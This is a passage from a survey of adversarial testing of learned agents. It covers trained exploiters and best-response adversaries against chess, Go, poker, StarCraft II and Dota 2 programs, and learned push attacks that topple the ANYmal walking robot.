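|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
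| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The top row uses random positions with four pieces besides pawns on each side, which rarely occur in strong play. The other rows use positions from a database of real games, and some of the errors in these positions would lose a game. In one master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it estimated Black's chance at zero because White could force mate.

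Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies positions to increase the disagreement. With 1,600 positions of search, board transformations changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of those from the genetic algorithm. Small disagreements were rarer with the genetic algorithm than with random sampling, so it was finding severe faults in particular.

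Stockfish, a chess program with a different kind of search, also failed all four checks on some positions, but its failure rate depends a good deal on the conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies such checks to language models, describes a replication of another consistency study. In the replication, Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper and when the positions came from real games.

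Consistency checks can expose a fault even in the strongest program in existence, whereas Lan's method needs a reliable examiner to do so. The checks don't show which of the two answers is wrong, and they miss any error that the program makes consistently. A program that called every position a draw would pass all four checks. More generally, Fluri and colleagues point out that finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none.

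### Learning a best response

Neither method measures exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain against a program. Timbers and colleagues estimate it by training an opponent against the frozen program, as the attacks on KataGo do, but their method also handles games with hidden cards. They call the trained opponent an approximate best response.

Hidden information makes the adversary's search harder, because it doesn't know which position it is in. It can work out the odds from how the victim has played. Let $s$ be everything the adversary has seen and $h$ a full history of the game that fits it, including the victim's cards. Then

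$$\Pr(h \mid s) = \frac{c(h)\,\pi_\nu(h)}{\sum_{h' \in s} c(h')\,\pi_\nu(h')},$$

where $c(h)$ is the probability of the deal and $\pi_\nu(h)$ is the probability that the victim would make the moves it made in $h$. Suppose a poker program is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones. When it bets, the adversary should put the chance of a strong hand at 80%.

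Before each move, the adversary walks forward through a search tree many times, each time starting from a new possible history drawn from these odds. The rest of the search and the training work much as they do for the adversary that attacked KataGo, with the victim's policy supplying the victim's replies.

When exploitability can be computed exactly, the adversary's lower bound is close to it. The 2022 version of the method recovered 98% of a random player's exploitability in Leduc poker. In seven small games, it recovered between 95% and 99.9% against harder opponents that had partly learned equilibrium play. Timbers and colleagues also compared two Leduc players with almost equal exploitability, one that always folds and one that had partly learned equilibrium play. The adversary took longer to learn to beat the second, a difference that exploitability alone does not reflect.

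The bound is much looser for Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The learned adversary beat it by 1.26 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. But an older method called local best response, which uses a shallow search and a hand-written rule for valuing hands, had already won 4.02 a hand from the original Slumbot by only checking and calling until the third betting round. Without that restriction, it won at most 0.76. The learned adversary used no poker expertise and won more than the unrestricted method, but less than a third as much as the restricted one.

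In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two replicas of AlphaZero that used 800 visits. One replica beat the other in 77% of their games, but the adversary won about 40% of its games against the stronger replica and only 20% against the weaker one. The team concluded that the weaker replica was less exploitable. These win rates are poor evidence for that conclusion, because an equal player would win half its games, so a win rate below 50% does not show that either replica is exploitable.

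The adversary won more often when it trained on a curriculum, first against AlphaZero with one visit, then 10, 50 and so on up to 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues break this down into 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits, which they estimate plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. The earlier win rates of 20% and 40% were therefore due more to a poorly trained adversary than to a robust victim. But a 65% win rate doesn't by itself show whether the adversary found a trick or plays better in general. The adversary trained against KataGo lost to amateurs, which showed that it wasn't a better player in general.

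### Cards, Pokémon and Stratego

ByteRL plays collectible card games, in which players build decks and then fight with them. Its designers say its training method converges to a Nash equilibrium, and it has beaten one of China's top ten Hearthstone players. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, attacked it in a simpler game, Legends of Code and Magic. They trained a small network to imitate ByteRL, using about 110,000 games that ByteRL had played against itself. The copy won 42% of its games against ByteRL, and they then trained it further with reinforcement learning to turn it into an adversary.

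Playing decks that ByteRL chose, the adversary won 90% of games against ByteRL when the cards came from 32 fixed pools, 80% with 256 pools and 54% with 1,024. Haluška and Schmid call ByteRL highly exploitable, but the trend suggests that the adversary was partly learning particular sets of cards. The real game generates a new pool every time, so the result for the full game could be much weaker.

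Trained opponents did better in competitive Pokémon battles. *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports that adversaries won nearly every game against each of four strong agents after 3 million training steps. The best agent had won matches against a player who qualified for the world championships, although strong human players could also learn to beat it after enough games. In Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained adversaries against successive versions of a program called Solly. The adversaries' winnings fell to about 0.25 units a round against the later versions, which suggests that training made Solly harder, but still possible, to exploit.

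Some recent tests of poker programs don't measure exploitability. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) plays its agents against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc poker and finds that they nearly break even. This rules out some bad mistakes, but it doesn't show that the agents are hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock also breaks even against perfect play, yet loses every round to an opponent who always shows paper. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sounder test for small games, computing the exact best response by linear programming, and warns that testing against fixed opponents can favor brittle agents.

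Nobody seems to have published a trained adversary for Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero or a leading shogi program by early December 2026. For Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces with hidden identities, the best evidence comes from a human adversary. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 games between the team's program, Ataraxos, and Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. The team told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for wins and draws. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen.

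This is a harder test than an ordinary match, because Niemeijer could look for a weakness and use it again. It is still a small search compared with training an adversary, and Pelrine learned how to beat KataGo only by studying an adversary's games. Approximate best response would need changes to work here, because it tracks every hand the victim might hold. That is feasible for the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em but not for the more than $10^{33}$ ways to arrange the pieces in Stratego. Timbers and colleagues suggest using a model to generate the opponent's moves during the search, or replacing the search with a different planning method. Ataraxos handles the hidden pieces with a network trained to predict them, and an adversary could perhaps do the same.

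## StarCraft II and Dota 2: exploiters in training and on public servers

The simulated runner practised against one adversary and then lost to the next, and KataGo also lost to a new adversary after nine rounds of practice. Both had already trained through self-play before they faced these adversaries, one at a time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, instead trained the agent AlphaStar alongside many opponents that were trained only to beat it.

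StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races, which have different units, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Most strategies have a counter, so self-play can easily cycle through the same strategies. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 human games. It then improved by reinforcement learning in a league of twelve learning agents and a growing number of their frozen copies. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

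### Who plays whom

The main agents, one for each race, are the ones that eventually play humans. Main exploiters search for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters search for strategies that no agent in the league can beat.

| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
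| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, or a mixture of current and older ones while it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or time runs out | Always |
| League exploiter (6) | All frozen players | When it beats every frozen player in over 70% of games, or time runs out | One time in four |

Playing all frozen players equally often would waste most games on opponents that the agent already beats. AlphaStar's matchmaking therefore gives agent $A$ the frozen opponent $B$ with probability

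$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p,$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents, and a larger $p$ concentrates play on the hardest ones. Suppose $p = 2$ and an agent beats three old players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. It then plays them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. A rare strategy that beats the agent gets a lot of attention this way, whereas an equal mixture of 900 players would let the agent ignore it.

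Each reset returns an exploiter to the network that imitates humans, so training repeatedly makes it search for a weakness again instead of refining its last attack. The starting point matters, as it did for the adversaries in Go and the humanoid games. AlphaStar's exploiters always start from human play, and every agent in the league is penalized for drifting away from it. This is a sensible way to prepare for human opponents, but it makes the league less likely to discover anything as odd as the humanoid blocker that lies on the floor.

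The exploiters became specialists. Vinyals and colleagues searched the league for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beats the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents only. The league contains more exploiters than main agents, but not enough to explain the difference.

### Average strength against the worst past opponent

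Vinyals and colleagues did shorter training runs on one map with one race to see which parts of the league mattered. Four of these runs used no exploiters and differed only in how they chose an agent's opponents. The table gives each agent's Elo rating, which measures average strength against a fixed set of test opponents, and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

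| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Win rate against worst past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play is almost as good as the best method when judged by average strength. But at a typical point in training, the self-play agent loses more than half its games to some earlier copy of itself. The average does not show that the agent has forgotten how to beat an opponent it once beat.

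Adding main exploiters to the mixed method raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the scale that Vinyals and colleagues use, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 76% of games against the version without exploiters. The comparison slightly favours training with exploiters, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full league, and agents that have practised against such players have an advantage. A second score, which compares the best mixture of players from each league, rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters and to 62% with league exploiters as well. This score is less informative about AlphaStar, because a league can earn it with its exploiters, while only a main agent plays in the end.

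Both measures use opponents that already exist, and Vinyals and colleagues do not report training new opponents against a finished main agent. They did find that main exploiters did worse as the league went on, and that main agents improved against 17 held-out opponents trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. These results are encouraging, but each main exploiter had limited training time before its reset and might have succeeded with more, as KataGo's cyclic adversary did.

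*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that each pursue a specified goal and find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's undirected ones. Few groups have the computing power to check such results at full scale. AlphaStar's twelve learners used 384 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days, while the imitation of the league described in *TStarBot-X* (2020) could process training data at only a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed.

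Humans beat AlphaStar's final agents in 29 of 90 games on the official game server. The agents won 25 of 30 games as one race and 18 of 30 as each of the other two, which put them above 99.8% of ranked players. The losses don't necessarily reveal a special weakness, because the server matches players with opponents of similar strength. AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it and plan against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. An earlier version had won all ten of its announced games against two professionals, but a prototype restricted to a human-like camera view then lost to one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz.

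### A Dota 2 bot that players learned to trick

OpenAI went further in letting people prepare. Its agents played Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march toward each base and attack whatever they meet. In the one-on-one version, a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a defensive tower. OpenAI's 2017 bot for this version beat several of the world's best players, and one of them called it unbeatable.

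OpenAI then set the bot up at a tournament and invited people to beat it by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three methods that worked in over 1,000 games:

- **Creep pulling.** The player catches the attention of the bot's creeps just as they appear and leads them away around the map. Dozens of them end up following the player, and the bot's undefended tower eventually falls.
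- **An unusual purchase.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, make the player much faster than the bot at the start, which is enough for a quick first kill. The player still has to turn that lead into a second one.
- **An early burst of damage.** The player lands three to five area attacks in quick succession before either hero has levelled up. This takes a lot of skill.

The last is close to ordinary good play. Creep pulling is more like the humanoid adversaries, because the player wins while hardly fighting the bot.

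During training, both copies of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot chose from a few dozen approved sets of items, so the bot never faced an opponent who bought anything else. A professional known as Pajkatt had already exploited this gap by buying a magic wand early, which restored enough health to win a fight that the bot had predicted it would win. OpenAI added that set of items to training and thought it could fix the later tricks in a similar way.

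Self-play did fix one weakness without help. A new version of the bot kept losing a lot of health in the opening minutes, and the developers nearly discarded it. The bot was luring opponents into attacking, which worked against other bots. After more self-play, it learned to counter the lure because both sides were already using it. Presumably neither copy ever led the other's creeps around the map, so the bot had no chance to learn to counter that tactic.

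### Four days against the public

OpenAI's next agent, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its ten months of training, in which it played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI randomized the heroes and items but used no exploiters, so Five's training was closer to ordinary self-play than AlphaStar's was.

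OpenAI (2018) reported that the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for Five before an early match in August 2018, and the humans won. Any team might lose with a bad enough selection, so the loss is weak evidence of a fault. In April 2019, Five beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reported that OG had chosen heroes to exploit Five's supposed trouble with early ambushes and randomness.

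OpenAI opened Five to the public five days later, partly to find out whether it was exploitable. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it. Five won 7,215 of them (99.4%), and 29 teams won the other 42. In 3,140 of Five's wins, the humans quit before the end, usually because they were losing. Without those games, Five's win rate is still 99.0%.

Five did not learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a team that found a way to win could use it again. The first human victory came after 459 games. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, one team won ten games. That was almost a quarter of Five's losses. WIN.gg describes winning streaks of three to ten games by two teams. Even a team as good as Five would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts,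 so the team that did it had probably found a reliable method. Neither report describes it.

The best clue to why Five loses is a viewer's impression that it fails to anticipate opponents it can't see, or a hero who keeps slipping away to attack an undefended part of the map. The viewer suggested this in a Reddit question session that nadipity, a member of OpenAI's team, hosted during the event. A developer replied that Five's reasoning is hard to compare with a human's, and didn't confirm the theory.

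### What a public record is worth

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found easy tricks against Five like those that work on hand-written game bots. The results support him, since thousands of motivated people played against Five, which never changed, and few won even once. The one-on-one bot had lost to three different tricks in about 1,000 games, so Five was harder to trick, at least for people in the time they had.

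The record doesn't establish much more than that. The average team played just over two games, too few for much trial and error, and most people would never think to try the kind of behaviour that beat the simulated runner. KataGo had been public for about three years before a trained adversary exposed its trouble with rings. The event also covered a small part of Dota 2, because OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which allows 6,188 of about 168 million possible teams of five.

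After the event, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with about 20% as much compute, and it won over 98% of its games against Five. Rerun probably won because it was a better player, not because it had found a trick like the ring of stones. Still, because such an opponent existed, Five was almost as exploitable in the strict sense as a program can be, even though it lost only 0.6% of its games to the public.

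### A controlled test with a population of opponents

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained one agent by self-play and another against a varied population in two small games, then ran new attacks on both. Neither the StarCraft II nor the Dota 2 project made this comparison. The defended agent trains against $n$ opponents that differ only in their random starting networks. The two sides take turns learning, starting with the opponents, and the side that isn't learning stays fixed. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the agent, so the procedure takes $n+1$ times as many training steps as training the agent alone.

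In *Laser Tag*, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost, on average, to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million, although some of the agents were not beaten. Agents trained against larger populations of opponents were harder to beat. When the population had 80 opponents, an adversary needed almost twice as many steps to get ahead as it did against agents trained by self-play.

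That is a small improvement for 81 times the compute. The defence works if we count only the attacker's training steps, as Czempin and Gleave do. For KataGo, Tseng and colleagues instead measured the attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's. By that measure, an attack on the self-play agent takes up to 60% of the victim's training compute, while an attack on the agent with 80 opponents takes roughly 2%. The first measure matters more to a company that can limit how often strangers play its agent, and the second matters more to anyone deciding how to allocate training compute.

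Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the defended agents on average. Self-play looks like the more robust method at the end of the experiment, but probably only because training was unstable. The adversaries' results against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, and a real attacker would keep the adversary from the point where it did best.

The second game, *Simple Push*, has two landmarks, one of which is the real target. The defender knows which, and the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The attack failed completely at first. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send one of 50 signals to the other at every step. The signals have no effect on the game, and a perfect player would ignore them, but adversaries playing the defender now scored almost twice as much as a normal defender. The attack failed with fewer than 25 signals.

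This is better evidence than the comparison of ants with humanoids for Gleave's idea that agents become more vulnerable as an adversary controls more of what they observe, because the bodies, rules and aims of the game stayed the same. But more signals also made training less stable, so the evidence isn't perfect.

Training against two opponents was enough to protect the aggressor in *Simple Push*, and training against sixteen did no better. Adversaries then needed at least as much training as their victim to get ahead, and they gained only a little even with twice as much. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and *Simple Push* has only a handful. If they are right, games like StarCraft II and Go need far more varied opponents, and varying only their random starting points may not be enough. The test also used only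 the original attack from the humanoid games, so a stronger attack might find more weaknesses.

### When the adversary is a teammate

All these methods assume that one player's loss is the other's gain. In a cooperative task, two players share a reward, and an adversary trained to lower its partner's reward can succeed by not doing its part. Suppose two robots have to carry a table through either the left or right doorway. They score 1 if they choose the same doorway, 0 if they choose different ones, and −1 if either drops the table. An adversary will always drop the table, and its partner learns nothing from this because it can't prevent it.

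In ordinary self-play, partners who share a reward learn to avoid each other's weaknesses instead of exploiting them, so the weaknesses remain and show up with a new partner. For example, two robots that always use the left doorway will score perfectly together until one of them is paired with a robot that prefers the right.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, allow the adversary only behaviour that would make sense with some partner. If $U(\nu, \alpha)$ is the shared reward when victim $\nu$ plays with adversary $\alpha$, the adversary solves

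$$\min_\alpha U(\nu, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to } \alpha \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some partner } \pi',$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. Dropping the table is not a best response to anyone. Going right is the best response to a partner who goes right, so the adversary may do that to a victim who always goes left. The victim can now improve. If it picks a doorway at random it averages 0.5 against any permitted adversary, and in a longer task it could learn to watch where its partner is heading. When the players' interests are fully opposed, the condition changes nothing, because hurting the victim is already the best response to it.

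Checking the condition directly would mean searching through all possible partners. Lauffer and colleagues instead add a third agent, the manipulator. The adversary practises with the manipulator and tries only to do well with it, which keeps the adversary's behaviour sensible. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that whatever the adversary learns will turn out badly with the victim. If $\theta$ stands for the adversary's weights, $m$ for the manipulator's and $\eta$ for the size of a learning step, then

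$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta U(\theta, m), \qquad m \leftarrow m - \eta\, \nabla_m U(\nu, \theta').$$

The first step trains the adversary to be a better partner for the manipulator. The second step computes how changing the manipulator would affect what the adversary learns, then changes the manipulator to lower the victim's reward. To attack the robot that always goes left, the manipulator goes right, and the adversary learns to follow it. The manipulator is no longer needed after training.

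Lauffer and colleagues use the same idea to attack frozen agents, train more robust ones and produce varied sets of partners. They report that it prevented self-sabotage and did better than existing methods in several standard cooperative games.

The condition is weaker than it looks in long tasks, because a strange enough partner can make almost any behaviour worthwhile. If some partner would carry the table only after seeing it dropped once, then dropping it is a best response, and a manipulator could learn to behave like that partner. Lauffer and colleagues also give the adversary a little practice with the real victim and reward the adversary when the two succeed together. They do this mainly to familiarise the adversary with the victim, but it should also discourage the adversary from dropping the table.

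## The ANYmal walking robot: small pushes and sensor errors chosen to topple it

A walking robot seldom has an opponent as a game player does, so an adversary trained against it represents the things that can go wrong on a walk, such as shoves, slips, misjudged tilts and awkward steering. Shi and colleagues trained such adversaries against ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kg from the Swiss company ANYbotics. One of the controllers they attacked had an excellent record outdoors, and they tried an attack on the physical robot as well as in simulation.

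### Two controllers

The simpler controller is blind, meaning it receives no information about the ground ahead, and it has no memory. It comes from the open-source software of *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021). The software simulates thousands of robots at once and can teach an ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Fifty times a second, the controller receives 48 numbers: the commanded speed and turn, the direction of gravity, the body's velocity, the position and speed of each joint, and its own previous output. A small neural network turns these into target positions for the twelve joints. Rudin and colleagues pushed their robots at random during training, but Shi and colleagues left out the random pushes, which makes this controller a fairly easy target. They use it mainly to show how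 their method works.

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the stronger controller, which also receives 208 measurements of ground height and a short history of the robot's joint movements. A memory lets it detect when its map of the ground is wrong. During training, random forces pushed the robot's body, and its feet sometimes slipped. The robot finished a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling. It also climbed up and down two steps when Miki and colleagues covered its sensors, so that the controller received random noise instead of a map.

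Team CERBERUS used this controller when it won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US Defense Department contest in which robots explore tunnels, underground city spaces and caves. Four ANYmals covered more than 1,700 m there without a fall.

### The adversary's reward

The adversary observes the same numbers as the controller and acts at the same rate. It learns by PPO, the algorithm that trained the humanoid adversaries, and maximises

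$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}} + r^{\text{aux}}_t\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty .$$

The first term, $-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}}$, takes one point from the adversary at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary loses fewer points the sooner the robot fails.

Falls are rare at first, so the auxiliary reward $r^{\text{aux}}$ gives the adversary hints along the way:

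$$r^{\text{aux}} = c_1\, g_z + c_2\left(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2\right) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\right).$$

Here $g_z$ is −1 when the body is level and rises as it tips over, and $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches. The torque at joint $j$ is $\tau_j$, which counts only once it exceeds a limit $\tau_{\text{lim},j}$. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the terms. The adversary therefore earns some reward for making the robot lurch or strain a motor, even if the robot doesn't fall.

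The last term of the objective penalises jerky attacks. Each $\theta_i$ holds the weights of one layer of the adversary's network, and its norm limits how much that layer can magnify a change in its input. If three layers can magnify a change by factors of at most 2, 3 and 1.5, the whole network can magnify it by at most 9. Keeping this product small makes the adversary's output vary smoothly as the robot moves. Without the penalty, the adversary jumped between the largest possible errors in opposite directions, which also toppled the robot but rarely happens with real sensors.

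### Why the opposite of a good walk isn't a fall

Shi and colleagues also tried a more obvious, zero-sum design, in which the adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's. The adversary learned to make the robot walk badly, off its commanded speed and with high torques, but never learned to make it fall.

The cause is the controller's reward, which mostly measures how well the robot walks. A fall ends the episode, after which neither side earns anything. Suppose the adversary can spoil the walk so that the controller earns −0.2 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the robot stumbling forever earns the adversary $0.2/(1-0.99) = 20$ points, and toppling it would stop the adversary from earning more. Under the reward that Shi and colleagues chose, the adversary loses 100 points, apart from the hints, if the robot never falls, so it does better by ending the episode.

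They also removed the parts of their reward one at a time:

| Adversary's reward | Training rounds until it settled | Robot falls? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the controller's reward | 320 | No |
| No cost for a robot still standing | 280 | No |
| No hints for tilting and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No hint for excessive torque | 720 | Yes |

The hints make the search two to three times faster, but the penalty for leaving the robot standing is essential. Without it, the adversary can probably get more reward by shaking a robot that stays up than by toppling it. A tester who left out the penalty would have seen the adversary's training converge without any falls, and might have declared the controller safe.

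Later work has rewarded the adversary in both ways. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still gives it the negative of a four-legged robot's reward. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) reward it for a humanoid robot's safety failures.

### Pushing the blind robot

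In the first experiment, the blind controller walks forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground while the adversary pushes its body horizontally. The push can reach 100 N along each axis, about a fifth of the robot's weight. At first the adversary is allowed to push to only one side, and it makes the robot fall every time.

Shi and colleagues compared this with four standard push tests within the same limits:

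- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a random push that changes every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength whose direction changes at random every two seconds
- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the four tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, so one can be 95% confident that a given test topples the robot in less than 0.3% of trials.

The short push of 100 N for 0.2 seconds changes the speed of a 50 kg robot by 0.4 m/s, while Rudin and colleagues' training pushes changed it by up to 1 m/s. The constant push is a more telling comparison, because a strong constant push delivers at least as much total force as the adversary, yet the robot leans into it and keeps walking. The adversary must therefore succeed by choosing when and where to push.

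The adversary can change its push fifty times a second, while the standard tests hardly change theirs at all, so random pushes that varied faster might also have caused some falls. But this difference probably doesn't explain all of the adversary's success. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a similar controller under random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, and a learned adversary with the same maximum force still toppled it.

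*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) criticizes researchers for decades of demonstrating legged robots with pushes that nobody could repeat exactly. A standards committee at ASTM is now developing a push-over test for legged robots. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) applies it to a Unitree Go2 by swinging a 500 g steel ball from a fixed height into the robot as it stands still. A buyer could use such a test to compare two robots fairly. But it covers only one kind of blow to a stationary robot, so passing it would be very weak evidence that a robot could withstand a sequence of pushes chosen to match its stride.

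### A hundred people with joysticks

Engineers often look for weaknesses by hand, shoving the robot or feeding it noise and watching what happens. To see how well this works, Shi and colleagues held a contest in which 100 volunteers with a background in robotics tried to topple the blind controller in simulation. Each had five minutes after learning the controls. They used joysticks to push the robot's body with up to 100 N along each axis, and could also change its sideways speed command by up to 0.5 m/s and its turning command by up to 0.5 rad/s.

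Only three of the 100 volunteers made the robot fall. Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary and limited it to make the comparison fairer. It couldn't observe the joints, because the volunteers saw only a picture of the robot, and it could change its output only five times a second, because people can't move a joystick much faster.

| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll speed in the fall |
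|---|---|---|
| First successful volunteer | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Second | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Third | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

The adversary toppled the robot faster and more violently than the volunteers did, but it had much more practice. Rudin and colleagues' software can run 4,000 robots for half a second each between updates, or 33 minutes of experience per update. An adversary trained that way would pass the volunteers' combined 500 minutes after about 15 updates, and the adversaries in the reward experiment took hundreds of updates. More of the volunteers would surely have succeeded if they had each had a week, or recordings of the adversary to study, as Pelrine had for KataGo.

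Shi and colleagues call the contest a first attempt and acknowledge that human skill at this task is hard to measure formally. Still, someone who knows robots and pushes by intuition for five minutes will miss this weakness 97% of the time, even in a controller that was never trained against pushes.

### Patching one side at a time

After the first attack, Shi and colleagues continued training the blind controller against the adversary, which could push to only one side. They then trained a new adversary that could push to either side. It toppled the retrained controller, mostly by pushing toward the side the first adversary couldn't use. The retraining didn't protect the controller against pushes it had left out, though it may still have worked against those it included.

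A second experiment supports the same point, using a weakness that the researchers planted on purpose. They trained the blind controller under random pushes, but only within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight back. They then measured how strong a constant push in each direction had to be to topple the robot and found, as expected, that it was weak against sideways pushes. The first adversary learned to topple the robot by pushing it left. Retraining made the robot more resistant to pushes to the left, but it was still weak against pushes to the right, and a second adversary found that weakness. After a second round of retraining, the robot resisted pushes to both sides much better.

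Retraining the simulated runner in *You Shall Not Pass* similarly stopped one trick but left the runner open to tripping. ANYmal's remaining weakness was nearly a mirror image of the first, yet retraining against the first hadn't fixed it. The test after the second round used constant pushes rather than a third adversary, so it is unknown whether the controller still had weak sides.

### The smallest force that topples the robot

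Asking whether an adversary can topple a robot is a crude test, because a strong enough push topples anything. Shi and colleagues propose asking how strong the pushes have to be. Write

$$F^*(\pi) = \min\{F : \text{some sequence of pushes no stronger than } F \text{ topples controller } \pi\}.$$

A robot with a larger $F^*$ is more robust, and the units of $F^*$ let an engineer compare it with the knocks a robot gets at work. In terms of basins, $F^*$ measures how far normal walking is from the nearest edge that pushes can reach when they are timed as badly as possible for the robot.

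To estimate $F^*$, the researchers trained an adversary under many different force limits and gave it the current limit as an input. They then lowered the limit step by step until the adversary could no longer topple the robot. They tested three versions of a simple controller that could also sense the terrain: one trained without random pushes, one trained with them, and one trained with them and then retrained against an adversary. For the third version, they trained a new adversary. Random pushes in training raised the force needed to topple the robot, and retraining against an adversary raised it further. Each controller's $F^*$ also depended on whether the robot was walking on flat ground, rough ground, stairs or boxes.

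Retraining raised the force needed to topple the robot, but all three versions still fell at some force. The force needed is more informative than the attacker's win rate, which could stay at 100% for all three versions.

Attacks can give only an upper bound on $F^*$, just as they do for the resources needed to attack KataGo. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes this limit for attacks in general. If an adversary topples the robot with 60 N, a better one might need only 40 N. Rankings can also mislead. If one controller falls at 60 N and another at 80 N, the second may have faced a poorly trained adversary. Retraining a controller in a way that makes attacks harder to learn would raise the estimate even if the true $F^*$ did not change.

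### Two channels at once

Against the stronger controller, the adversary has three channels: the commands, the readings of the body's orientation, and forces on the feet that imitate stumbling and slipping. Shi and colleagues set these limits:

| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed commands | ±0.5 m/s |
| Turning command | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in roll, pitch and yaw readings | ±3° |
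| Forces on the feet | ±15 N |

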